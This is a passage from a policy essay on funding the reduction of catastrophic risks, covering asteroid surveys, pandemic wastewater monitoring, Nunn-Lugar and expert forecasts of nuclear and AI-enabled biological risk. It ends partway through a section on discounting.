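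*Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund that the foundation had set up to pay for the study. The foundation's spokesman conceded that orbiting laser platforms would have to wait. The Lifeboat Foundation's donor list includes gifts to the fund of $2,000, $1,500, $300 and $50. Money came in slowly, although the study was probably the best purchase on that list, since a negative answer would have removed a hazard for less than the price of a car.

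Ashlee Vance reported in Bloomberg Businessweek in 2011 that the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 and spent most of it on conferences and papers. In *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* (2021), the cryptocurrency news site Protos traced 13 of the foundation's bitcoin addresses. They had received coins worth about $1.9 million at the time of deposit, and held about $1.2 million. Some of those coins may not have come from donors, because the foundation had spent some of its bitcoin on mining equipment and may have received the proceeds at the same addresses. The American tax authorities had revoked the foundation's tax exemption in May 2020 because it had not made the required filings for three years. In a later article, *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, Protos found the listed wallets nearly empty and no public evidence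 of work on the shields.

BioShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats are still among the Lifeboat Foundation's programmes, but InfoShield no longer appears under that name. In late 2025 the foundation held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $25,000. The activities it listed for donors were mainly an anthology of stories and essays, a redesigned website, nearly 150,000 blog posts, and conferences at which its advisers had spoken.

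Lifeboat's defenders could answer that it set out to write outlines and did so years before the subject was respectable. Some of its early donors also became important to the field. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gave Lifeboat $10,600 and later gave tens of millions of dollars to other existential-risk organisations. Nobody can say whether Lifeboat influenced him, but the larger sums went to groups with staff and a research agenda.

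### A mandate without money

The search for asteroids had a defined goal and a cost estimate from the beginning. In 1992 a NASA workshop published the Spaceguard Survey report, which proposed six new telescopes to look for asteroids more than a kilometre across. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or $300 million over 25 years. In 1994, the year astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter, the House science committee directed NASA to work with other countries and catalogue 90% of these asteroids within ten years. NASA adopted the goal in 1998.

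Congress never bought the six telescopes. Instead, NASA spent a few million dollars a year on existing ones, including some owned by the Air Force, and reached the goal only a few years late. The original plan had overestimated what the job required, partly because electronic cameras and computers improved quickly.

Early progress may have made the next goal, the 140-metre target that Congress set in 2005, look easier than it was. There are roughly 25,000 objects of at least that size, compared with about a thousand kilometre-sized ones, and they are much fainter. The law provided no matching money. NASA reported in 2007 that it could not start a new programme within its existing budget, and in fiscal 2009 the search still received only about $4 million. Funding had risen to $40 million by 2014, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that only one full-time employee was overseeing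 the work.

NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. This gave the work a name and a place in the agency, but in May 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The auditors describe friction inside NASA over future funding decisions and the need for detailed long-range plans from the office, and they attribute the lack of such plans partly to understaffing. An understaffed programme can therefore stay small even when its managers and critics agree that it should grow.

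The delay has persisted despite public support. The auditors cite a poll in which six in ten Americans ranked monitoring asteroids among NASA's top priorities. But few voters choose a candidate on this issue, and a legislator who has voted for the goal can claim credit for it without funding it.

NASA did not confirm funding for the final design and construction of the NEO Surveyor telescope until November 2022, seventeen years after the law. Even then, tight budgets forced it to spread the spending over more years, which moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that in 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's total budget by 24% and its science budget, which pays for planetary defence, by 47%. Congress protected NEO Surveyor that year,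 but a project that takes a decade needs Congress to fund it every year.

The 2005 mandate was still useful because without it the telescope would have been one more scientific mission competing with the rest. The mandate also gave supporters a missed deadline to point to, and in 2022 Congress ordered NASA to prioritise the telescope and report every year until the agency reaches the 90% goal.

### A telescope paid for by donations

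The B612 Foundation, whose leaders included the former astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart, tried to do the job privately. Lu told Smithsonian Magazine that the idea came from a talk in which he explained that the search needed a space telescope. A listener asked why he didn't just build one, and Lu said it might cost a few hundred million dollars. The listener had recently given to the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, which was raising around $400 million for a new wing, and nobody there seemed to find the sum impossible.

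B612 announced the telescope, Sentinel, in 2012. On paper, its campaign was far ahead of Lifeboat's. Sentinel was meant to meet the 140-metre goal that Congress had set but not funded. Ball Aerospace, which had built an earlier infrared telescope for NASA, would build it. NASA agreed to give technical advice and to receive Sentinel's data through its own antennas, help worth roughly $30 million. In return, B612 would share the data. The agreement scheduled the construction contract to start in November 2012 and the launch for December 2016, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*.

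The cost was less certain. An account of Lu's 2013 talk at the Long Now Foundation lists a cost of $200 million, a five-year timeline, a launch in 2018 and a first fundraising target of $20 million. SpaceNews gives the cost as $450 million. The figures may cover different things, but a donor who heard both would have had reason to hesitate.

B612 raised $1.6 million in 2013, when it needed $30 million to $40 million a year, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*. At that rate, raising $450 million would have taken about 280 years. NASA ended the agreement in August 2015 because B612 had not started development on time and NASA could no longer afford to hold money in reserve for it. B612 said it would carry on, but later gave up Sentinel and turned to software that finds asteroids in existing images from other telescopes.

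The comparison with a museum was misleading. A museum can name a gallery after a donor, and it can build a smaller wing if the appeal falls short. An early donor to Sentinel was betting that hundreds of millions of dollars would follow, because an unfinished space telescope can't find asteroids. Donors who compared causes by deaths avoided had another reason to hold back. Open Philanthropy, which looked into asteroid detection while B612 was raising funds, cited a 2010 estimate that the remaining danger was equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year.

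Some scientists thought that Sentinel had done harm. Mark Sykes, a planetary scientist, said the promise of a free telescope was stopping NASA from making its own investment. He had an interest in the matter, since he belonged to the team behind NEOCam, the rival telescope that later became NEO Surveyor. The timing partly supports him, since NASA named NEOCam as one of five semi-finalists for funding in the month after it dropped Sentinel. But Sentinel was at most one of several reasons for NASA's delay, because the NEOCam team had also applied in 2006 and 2010, before anyone had announced Sentinel, without winning a mission.

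### A national design and a small pilot

The Nucleic Acid Observatory project started with a priced plan, a 2021 design for a national network that would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. The running cost alone exceeds the annual budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about $9 billion. One reason for the expense is that human viruses make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find a rare virus.

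No government took up the full design. The work continued at SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose staff set out to learn how small a useful system could be. With university partners, they sequence sewage from several American cities, and they have collected nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston. They look for sequences that are becoming more common, and for fragments in which a known virus is joined to something that does not belong there, which can be a sign of engineering. A grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly a six-thousandth of what the national network would cost to build, let the team sequence far more from 2025.

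By 2025 the observatory had a deliverable, a team, a pilot and a first funder, but no legal mandate and no recurring federal budget. The CDC is the most obvious agency to take it over, having run a national wastewater programme since 2020, though that programme mostly tests for pathogens already on its list. The pilot should help to correct the 2021 cost estimate, which rested on assumptions about how much sequencing an early warning needs. Measured costs and a smaller first request will strengthen any future case to Congress for funding.

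Until then the pilot depends heavily on one donor, and donors leave for reasons that have little to do with any particular grantee. The FTX Future Fund promised about $160 million in grants in 2022, many of them for work on pandemics and AI, and stopped paying that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The MacArthur Foundation, which in some years had supplied more than half of the private money for nuclear policy work, withdrew from the field soon afterwards because it had concluded that it was unlikely to reach its main goal. Groups that had built expertise over decades had to shrink or find another funder. A second funder who pays even a fifth of the budget can keep a core team together if the main donor leaves.

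### From a foundation's study to a law

The Nunn-Lugar programme went from a study to a law within weeks. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, had been funding Harvard research on what might happen to them. The physicist Ashton Carter and his Harvard colleagues warned that warheads could be stolen, sold or left under the control of several new states.

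Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, had just failed to get Congress to approve $1 billion in aid to the Soviet Union. Few members wanted to send money to an old enemy during a recession. On 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Nunn together with Carter and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Two days later the senators made the case to colleagues over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

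The second request succeeded partly because it was smaller and narrower than the first and had a sponsor from each party. Senators could defend it at home as spending on American security. It also required no new money at first, since the $400 million would come out of the existing defence budget. This made the vote easier but slowed the start, because Pentagon officials had to take the money from other accounts, whose managers resisted. Some of the authority to spend it lapsed before it was used. From fiscal 1994 the programme had its own appropriation, generally several hundred million dollars a year. By the early 2010s it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had long since given up the warheads they had inherited.

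It is hard to say how much of this Carnegie caused. Nunn was already looking for a way to pay for the work, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August, newspapers were covering the danger widely. Without the Harvard study, Congress might still have acted a few months later, but that delay would have mattered that winter, and the foundation had paid for the research before the senators needed it. Carnegie also stayed within American tax rules, which penalise private foundations for funding lobbying but allow them to pay for nonpartisan research and show it to legislators.

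### Advocacy or direct work

Some donors conclude from cases like this that advocacy is the best use of their money, because governments have far more to spend. The $300 million that Congress gave NEO Surveyor for fiscal 2026 is nearly 190 times what B612 raised in 2013. A donor who could shift even a small part of such a budget would do more than one who paid for equipment directly.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the headline ratio leaves out three things. A campaign changes only the chance that a government pays. Some of the public money it wins may come from other protective work. And an agency may achieve less with each dollar than the donor would have. Suppose a $5 million campaign raises the chance of a $1 billion programme by two percentage points.

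| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the campaign | $5 million |
| Public programme | $1 billion |
| Rise in its chance of approval | 2 percentage points |
| Expected public money | $20 million |
| After removing the half that would have gone to similar work | $10 million |
| If each public dollar achieves half as much as a donor's | equivalent to $5 million |

The campaign first looked four times as good as direct spending, but it turns out to be only equally good. It would be much better than direct spending if there were less displacement or the agency were more efficient, and worse if the rise were one point instead of two.

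The rise in the chance of approval matters most, and almost nobody can measure it. One of the few estimates comes from the survey by Williams and colleagues, in which the median expert expected a $500 million push for the nuclear crisis network to raise the chance by ten percentage points. At that rate, $50 million a point, the campaign in the table would have cost $100 million. Persuading every nuclear power to cooperate is harder than persuading one Congress, so the rate is probably too high for most campaigns, though nobody knows by how much.

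Very large budgets make the problem worse. Building the Nucleic Acid Observatory and running it for ten years would cost about $122 billion. If the $3 million grant raised the chance of that happening by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would bring in an expected $12 million of public money, four times its cost. No observer could detect such a small change. The same calculation would justify almost any campaign for a big enough programme, including several of Lifeboat's.

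Nunn-Lugar is also a poor guide to the average campaign, because people remember it for having worked. A fair estimate would include campaigns that led to a report and a hearing but no law. In 2014, Open Philanthropy listed advocacy among the options for reducing global catastrophic risks, but admitted that it did not understand the track record of the organisations in the field well. At the time, these were a handful of groups with a few million dollars a year between them.

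Shulman and Thornley make a more ambitious case for political work. They think advocates should ask governments to apply their ordinary cost-benefit tests to catastrophes, rather than ask voters to accept large sacrifices for distant generations. Officials already use such tests, and a change in how they apply them could affect every protective programme at once. Winning that change would also cost a campaign much less than winning each programme separately. But a new administration can reverse guidance more easily than it can close a working programme. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised its instructions for cost-benefit analysis, lowering the yearly rate at which agencies discount future benefits. President Trump revoked the revision in January 2025.

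Direct work and advocacy overlap more than the comparison implies. Carter's study, which Carnegie funded as direct work, became the core of a lobbying effort a few weeks later. SecureBio's pilot warns of outbreaks in a few cities and also produces the cost figures that a request to Congress would need. If a countermeasure still lacks a design or a price, the first few million dollars are probably better spent on working those out than on advocacy, because a legislator who is persuaded too early can offer little except a mandate. The case for advocacy is much stronger when the design exists and only a government can act, as with a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, because little direct work is left for a donor to fund.

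## Estimating how far a programme would lower the risk

It helps to estimate the baseline risk separately from the share of it that a programme would remove, because evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other. Astronomers know fairly well how often asteroids hit Earth, but they can't infer from that whether a spacecraft could push one aside. AI researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from giving dangerous help, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a baseline.

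A single figure for the reduction combines two estimates, the initial risk and the share of it that the programme would remove, without showing either. The cut of 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assume could mean removing a tenth of a 1% risk or a hundredth of a 10% risk, and a sceptic would need different arguments against each.

### Baselines from the historical record

The reduction in risk is easiest to estimate for hazards whose frequency can be measured, such as asteroid impacts. Lunar craters and telescope surveys suggest that an asteroid at least 140 metres across hits Earth about once in 20,000 years, which is a 0.5% chance per century. Raising the catalogued share of these asteroids from 45% to 90% would give warning of another 45% of impacts, or about 0.22 percentage points of the risk per century. If deflection worked half the time, which is the only pure guess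 in this calculation, the search and the spacecraft together would remove 0.11 points.

Natural pandemics have a shorter record. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and a coronavirus caused another in 2020, an average of one every 20 to 25 years. But only the 1918 pandemic killed more than 1% of humanity. One such event in about a century is compatible with a true rate of once in 30 years or once in 500 years.

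We can put an upper limit on the risk of an event even if it has never happened. If something has not happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its annual chance is below 3/*n*. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, which puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 100,000 a year. (The true risk may have been higher than this record suggests, since nobody would be here to count if humanity had gone extinct.) Nuclear weapons have existed for only eight decades, so the same rule puts the annual chance of a large nuclear war below about 4%, a limit too high to conflict with almost anyone's estimate.

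To estimate the frequency of a disaster larger than any on record, researchers often extrapolate from smaller ones. The death tolls of wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law:

*chance that an event kills more than x people = (x₀ / x)^α*

Here *x₀* is the smallest death toll at which the pattern holds, and *α* sets how quickly larger events become rarer. Suppose an epidemic kills more than 10 million people once every 50 years. An epidemic that kills more than a billion would then come once every 500 years if *α* is 0.5, but once every 5,000 years if *α* is 1. A few dozen historical epidemics may not be enough to tell which value is right. The method also assumes that the largest events have the same causes as the smaller ones, so it is a poor guide to engineered viruses.

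To estimate the risk of nuclear war, analysts use near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Suppose a serious one happens every 20 years on average. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in war, the risk over 20 years is about 2%, but if the chance is 1 in 5, the risk is about 18%. Historians can argue about the number of near misses, but the chance that each would have led to war is a judgement. An alarm that an officer recognised as false is evidence both that false alarms happen and that officers catch them. Analysts also have few cases to learn from. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible.

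### Fault trees and imagined disasters

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. Where several failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one is enough, the analyst adds them, which is approximately right if they are small. Engineers use the method for systems whose parts they can test, so it suits laboratory accidents and faulty warning systems.

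It appeals to funders mainly because it can produce both estimates at once. Suppose a serious false alarm has a 5% chance of reaching a national leader in any year, and the leader has a 2% chance of launching in response. False alarms then contribute 0.1% a year to the risk. If deliberate escalation contributes another 0.2%, the total is 0.3%. A review of warning systems that halved the number of false alarms would lower the total to 0.25%, a relative reduction of one sixth. Someone who accepted the rest of the tree but thought that deliberate escalation contributed 2% a year would conclude that the review removed only about a fortieth of the risk.

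A fault tree cannot include a failure that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty with advanced AI. A regulator assessing a new drug already knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, analysts cannot yet list the harms whose probabilities they would estimate, and they tend to infer future dangers from past ones.

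Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause, with both groups repeating the work regularly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The federal government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposal would make expert judgement more orderly. It might raise some fears but calm others, because an implausible story looks less likely once someone has to spell out every step. But underwriters usually set prices from past claims, and it is unclear why they would be good at pricing events that have produced none.

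The evidence about a programme's effect is usually just as indirect. An engineer can measure how many particles a respirator stops, and a hospital trial can measure how many infections it prevents among nurses. Neither can measure how much a national stockpile would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which also depends on the virus and on whether people wear the respirators. Evaluators have to use judgement for the remaining steps, and for hotlines and treaties they have to use it for nearly every step from the programme to the reduction in risk.

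### Six policies against nuclear war

The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest attempt to collect such judgements about nuclear war. It surveyed 41 superforecasters and 110 experts, who needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, one about how a catastrophe might happen and the other about policies to prevent it.

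Estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, meaning more than 10 million deaths within five years, varied widely among both experts and superforecasters. The experts' median was 5%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the middle half of theirs ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%. Participants with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates trusted deterrence, and some thought that a war would kill 10 million people only if it involved attacks on major cities, which they considered unlikely.

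Participants then estimated the effect of six policies: the crisis communications network, failsafe reviews by every nuclear-armed state, limits on AI in nuclear command systems, ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, a treaty against producing more material for bombs, and an end to the American president's sole authority to order a launch. The table gives the median answers, with absolute reductions in percentage points in brackets. The last two columns show the chance of adoption without and with $500 million for a nonprofit team to campaign for the policy.

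| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Adoption: experts | Adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% (0.85) | 15% (0.1) | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% (0.5) | 10% (0.1) | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
| Limits on AI in command systems | 20% (0.5) | 7% (0.04) | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Test ban | 10% (0.05) | 5% (0.01) | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
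| End of sole authority | 10% (0.1) | 3% (0.02) | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Treaty on bomb material | 9% (0.01) | 3% (0.01) | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
| All six together | 50% (2) | 42% (0.3) | – | – |

Multiplying the medians gives larger reductions than the experts' absolute estimates do. For the crisis network, multiplication gives 1.25 points, but the median of the experts' absolute estimates was 0.85. For the treaty on bomb material, multiplication gives 0.45 points, but the experts' median was 0.01 because 42% of them expected no effect. The medians of the absolute estimates are safer to use.

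Each policy can remove only the risk that the others leave, so the experts' six separate cuts, which total 94%, can't simply be added. If the policies worked independently, the combined cut would be about 65%. The experts' median estimate for the combined cut was 50%, so they apparently expected some of the policies to prevent the same wars. The superforecasters' separate answers imply a combined cut of about 36%, slightly less than the 42% they gave. They may have thought the policies would reinforce one another, or the difference may come from comparing the medians of different questions.

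About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected that ending sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow an American response and weaken deterrence. Participants who doubted the value of failsafe reviews said that accidents contribute little to the danger, so their disagreement with other participants was about one branch of the fault tree.

The table warrants caution for three reasons. Few of the experts came from Russia, China or the Koreas, although these countries' governments would have to adopt most of the policies. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another of their answers or their written explanation, and Williams and colleagues discarded those answers. Experts with longer careers tended to expect less from the policies, so a more senior panel might have estimated smaller cuts in risk.

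### What a grant would buy

A campaign buys only a better chance of adoption, so the effects in the table have to shrink accordingly:

*reduction bought = (chance of adoption with funding − chance without it) × reduction if adopted*

By the experts' figures, a $500 million grant for the crisis network would lower the risk by an expected tenth of 0.85 percentage points, or 8.5 basis points. An evaluator who treated adoption as certain would put the reduction at 85 basis points.

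| $500 million campaign | Rise in chance of adoption | Cut if adopted | Cut the grant buys | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 10 points | 0.85 points | 8.5 basis points | $59 million |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 8 points | 0.1 points | 0.8 basis points | $625 million |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 15 points | 0.5 points | 7.5 basis points | $67 million |
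| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 3 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 basis points | $1.7 billion |

Even these results are probably too favourable. Williams and colleagues also calculated the ratio between each participant's estimates of the chance of adoption with and without the money, and the experts' median ratio for the network was 1.4. That would raise a 15% chance to 21% instead of 25%, and the grant would then lower the risk by about 5 basis points. The questions about adoption also allowed three more years for the network to be adopted than the questions about effects did, and a network that arrived late would protect fewer of the years before 2045.

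The multiplication also assumes that a network adopted because of a campaign would work as well as any other. It might work less well, because the governments easiest to persuade may already talk to each other, and a hotline is most useful between governments that do not.

Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They asked only about the chance of passing 10 million deaths, and much of the value of prevention probably comes from averting wars that would kill far more. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the 8.5 basis point reduction in risk estimated by the experts would save 8,500 expected lives at about $59,000 each. If the average catastrophe killed 500 million, the cost per life would be about $1,200. A policy that is good at preventing limited wars may also do little to prevent the largest ones. The figures are more useful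 for comparing the six policies, since all share the same threshold. When participants ranked where they would like the $500 million to go, majorities of both groups put the network and failsafe reviews in their top three.

### AI and engineered pandemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is a similar study of how AI might change the risk from biology. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. This threshold is a hundredth of the one in the nuclear survey.

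The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed both that AI companies kept their models' weights private and made the models resist attempts to talk them out of their restrictions, and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

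The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk, but only within that scenario. If the scenario had a 20% chance of coming true, it would contribute 0.17 points to the safeguards' expected effect. A funder would then have to multiply this effect by the chance that a grant brought about the safeguards.

A more explicit way to estimate such numbers is to start with historical attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines past cases with expert estimates of each step between a model's abilities and an epidemic. In its main scenario, AI lets another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected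 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Readers can dispute that figure directly, which is harder with a forecaster's overall impression.

Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. Later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about nearly the same event in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%. The fivefold jump that the first panel predicted did not appear in the second panel's forecasts once the condition was met. The two panels had different members, so this does not mean that any forecaster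 was inconsistent.

Parry and colleagues also compared forecasts with a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025.

| Completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
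| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI models made no statistically significant difference. When 65 of the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said in advance how they would update if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and their median rose to 0.7% in that case. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial, so its result may already be out of date. But the exercise gives funders a way to connect a measurable outcome to a risk that they cannot measure.

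### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the nuclear survey is smaller than the gaps for AI and engineered pathogens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For engineered pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. A programme that cut the extinction risk from engineered pathogens by a tenth would therefore lower it by 10 basis points on the experts' estimate, but by only 0.1 basis points on the superforecasters'.

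Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of discussion and had changed each other's estimates little, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts' estimates could be too high because people who already fear a hazard are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, so their estimates could be too low for a technology without precedent.

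Early results partly support both sides. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts gave 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, but the median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

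The participants who were most accurate on the early questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the least accurate. Accuracy on those questions therefore did not show whose long-term estimates to believe, which the institute had hoped it would.

The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than expertise does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question came with examples of low-probability events and their odds. People with no practice in telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 may choose a number that sounds small. A funder who commissions a survey should therefore supply such examples, or at least ask the question in two ways and compare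 the answers.

### Forecasting an escalating war

Kwong and colleagues studied how much informed people disagree about nuclear escalation when they consider the same crisis. In 2024 they held three workshops, on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China, attended by 36 people including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Participants in each workshop considered four fictional crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that a crisis would climb each step of a ladder: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state. They could also add routes that skipped steps.

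In one of the China crises, the estimates for the final step differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis restarted every second, one participant's figures implied a strike on the United States after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The paper also cites a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, which Kwong and colleagues describe as seven orders of magnitude.

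Kwong and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to how little anyone understands about escalation, and only secondarily to the method. The method probably matters more than they suggest. Someone who puts each of the five steps at 10% gets a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, while someone who puts each at 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the result. The paper acknowledges that some participants also struggled with conditional probability. The survey by Williams and colleagues, which asked for one overall figure, produced a much narrower range, but this may only be because people feel safer naming numbers like 1% or 5%.

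Participants in different workshops agreed more closely on where a reduction would help most. Their figures generally implied that it would help most near the top of the ladder, because most routes to a strike on the United States passed through those steps. But when the organisers asked for a practical way to make those steps less likely, participants often struggled to think of one. The paper suggests working on early nuclear alerts instead. Participants estimated a 40% to 45% chance that an alert would come before another 100 people had died, and governments can study real alerts from past crises.

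### From short questions to distant ones

Skilled forecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about six months. AI systems now do about as well on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) found that several AI systems matched superforecasters on another benchmark, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

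A funder could therefore have an AI system estimate the effects of hundreds of policies for less than a human panel charges for six. But these systems have proved themselves only on short-term questions. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions a few years ahead showed no link to their beliefs about the end of the century, so there is no good reason yet to assume that people or AI systems that are accurate over a few months will also be accurate about rare events decades away.

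Waiting for the outcome will not do much to show which forecast was right either. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but even if 20% was correct, there was an 80% chance of that result. The two nuclear forecasts for 2045, 5% and 1%, are even harder to tell apart. If someone now considers them equally likely to be right and no catastrophe happens by 2045, they should then think there is only about a 51% chance that the 1% forecast was the right one.

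Forecasts of the steps towards a catastrophe will be easier to check than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. The experts in the nuclear survey gave a 10% chance of armed conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than the United States by 2030, with more than 500 deaths in a year, and a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The superforecasters' medians were 5.5% and 19%. The results of a few dozen such questions could show which group is better at forecasting events that might lead to nuclear war, but not how often those events would lead to it.

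## Weighing costs against the lives of people now alive

To decide whether to pay for a programme that is forecast to cut some risk by a tenth of a percentage point, a finance ministry needs to express that benefit in the same unit as the cost. For road safety and clean air, officials already do this by putting a price on small changes in people's chance of dying. The same method seems to justify far more protection against catastrophes than governments now fund, even if they count only people alive today.

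### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk that together prevent one death on average. It is not the price of any particular person. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

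Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do. For the second method, Shulman and Thornley give the examples of bike helmets, smoke alarms and the extra wages that firms pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. Both methods have weaknesses. People answering a survey spend no real money, and often offer nearly the same sum for a small cut in risk as for one ten times larger. Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones.

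The amount people will pay also depends on what they can afford. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that European estimates of this amount are about half the American ones. A poorer country that used its own figure would therefore reject some programmes that a richer country would accept, even if they saved the same number of lives at the same cost in both countries.

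### Discounting

Agencies also mark down benefits that arrive later. With a yearly discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has this value today:

*value today = B / (1 + r)^t*

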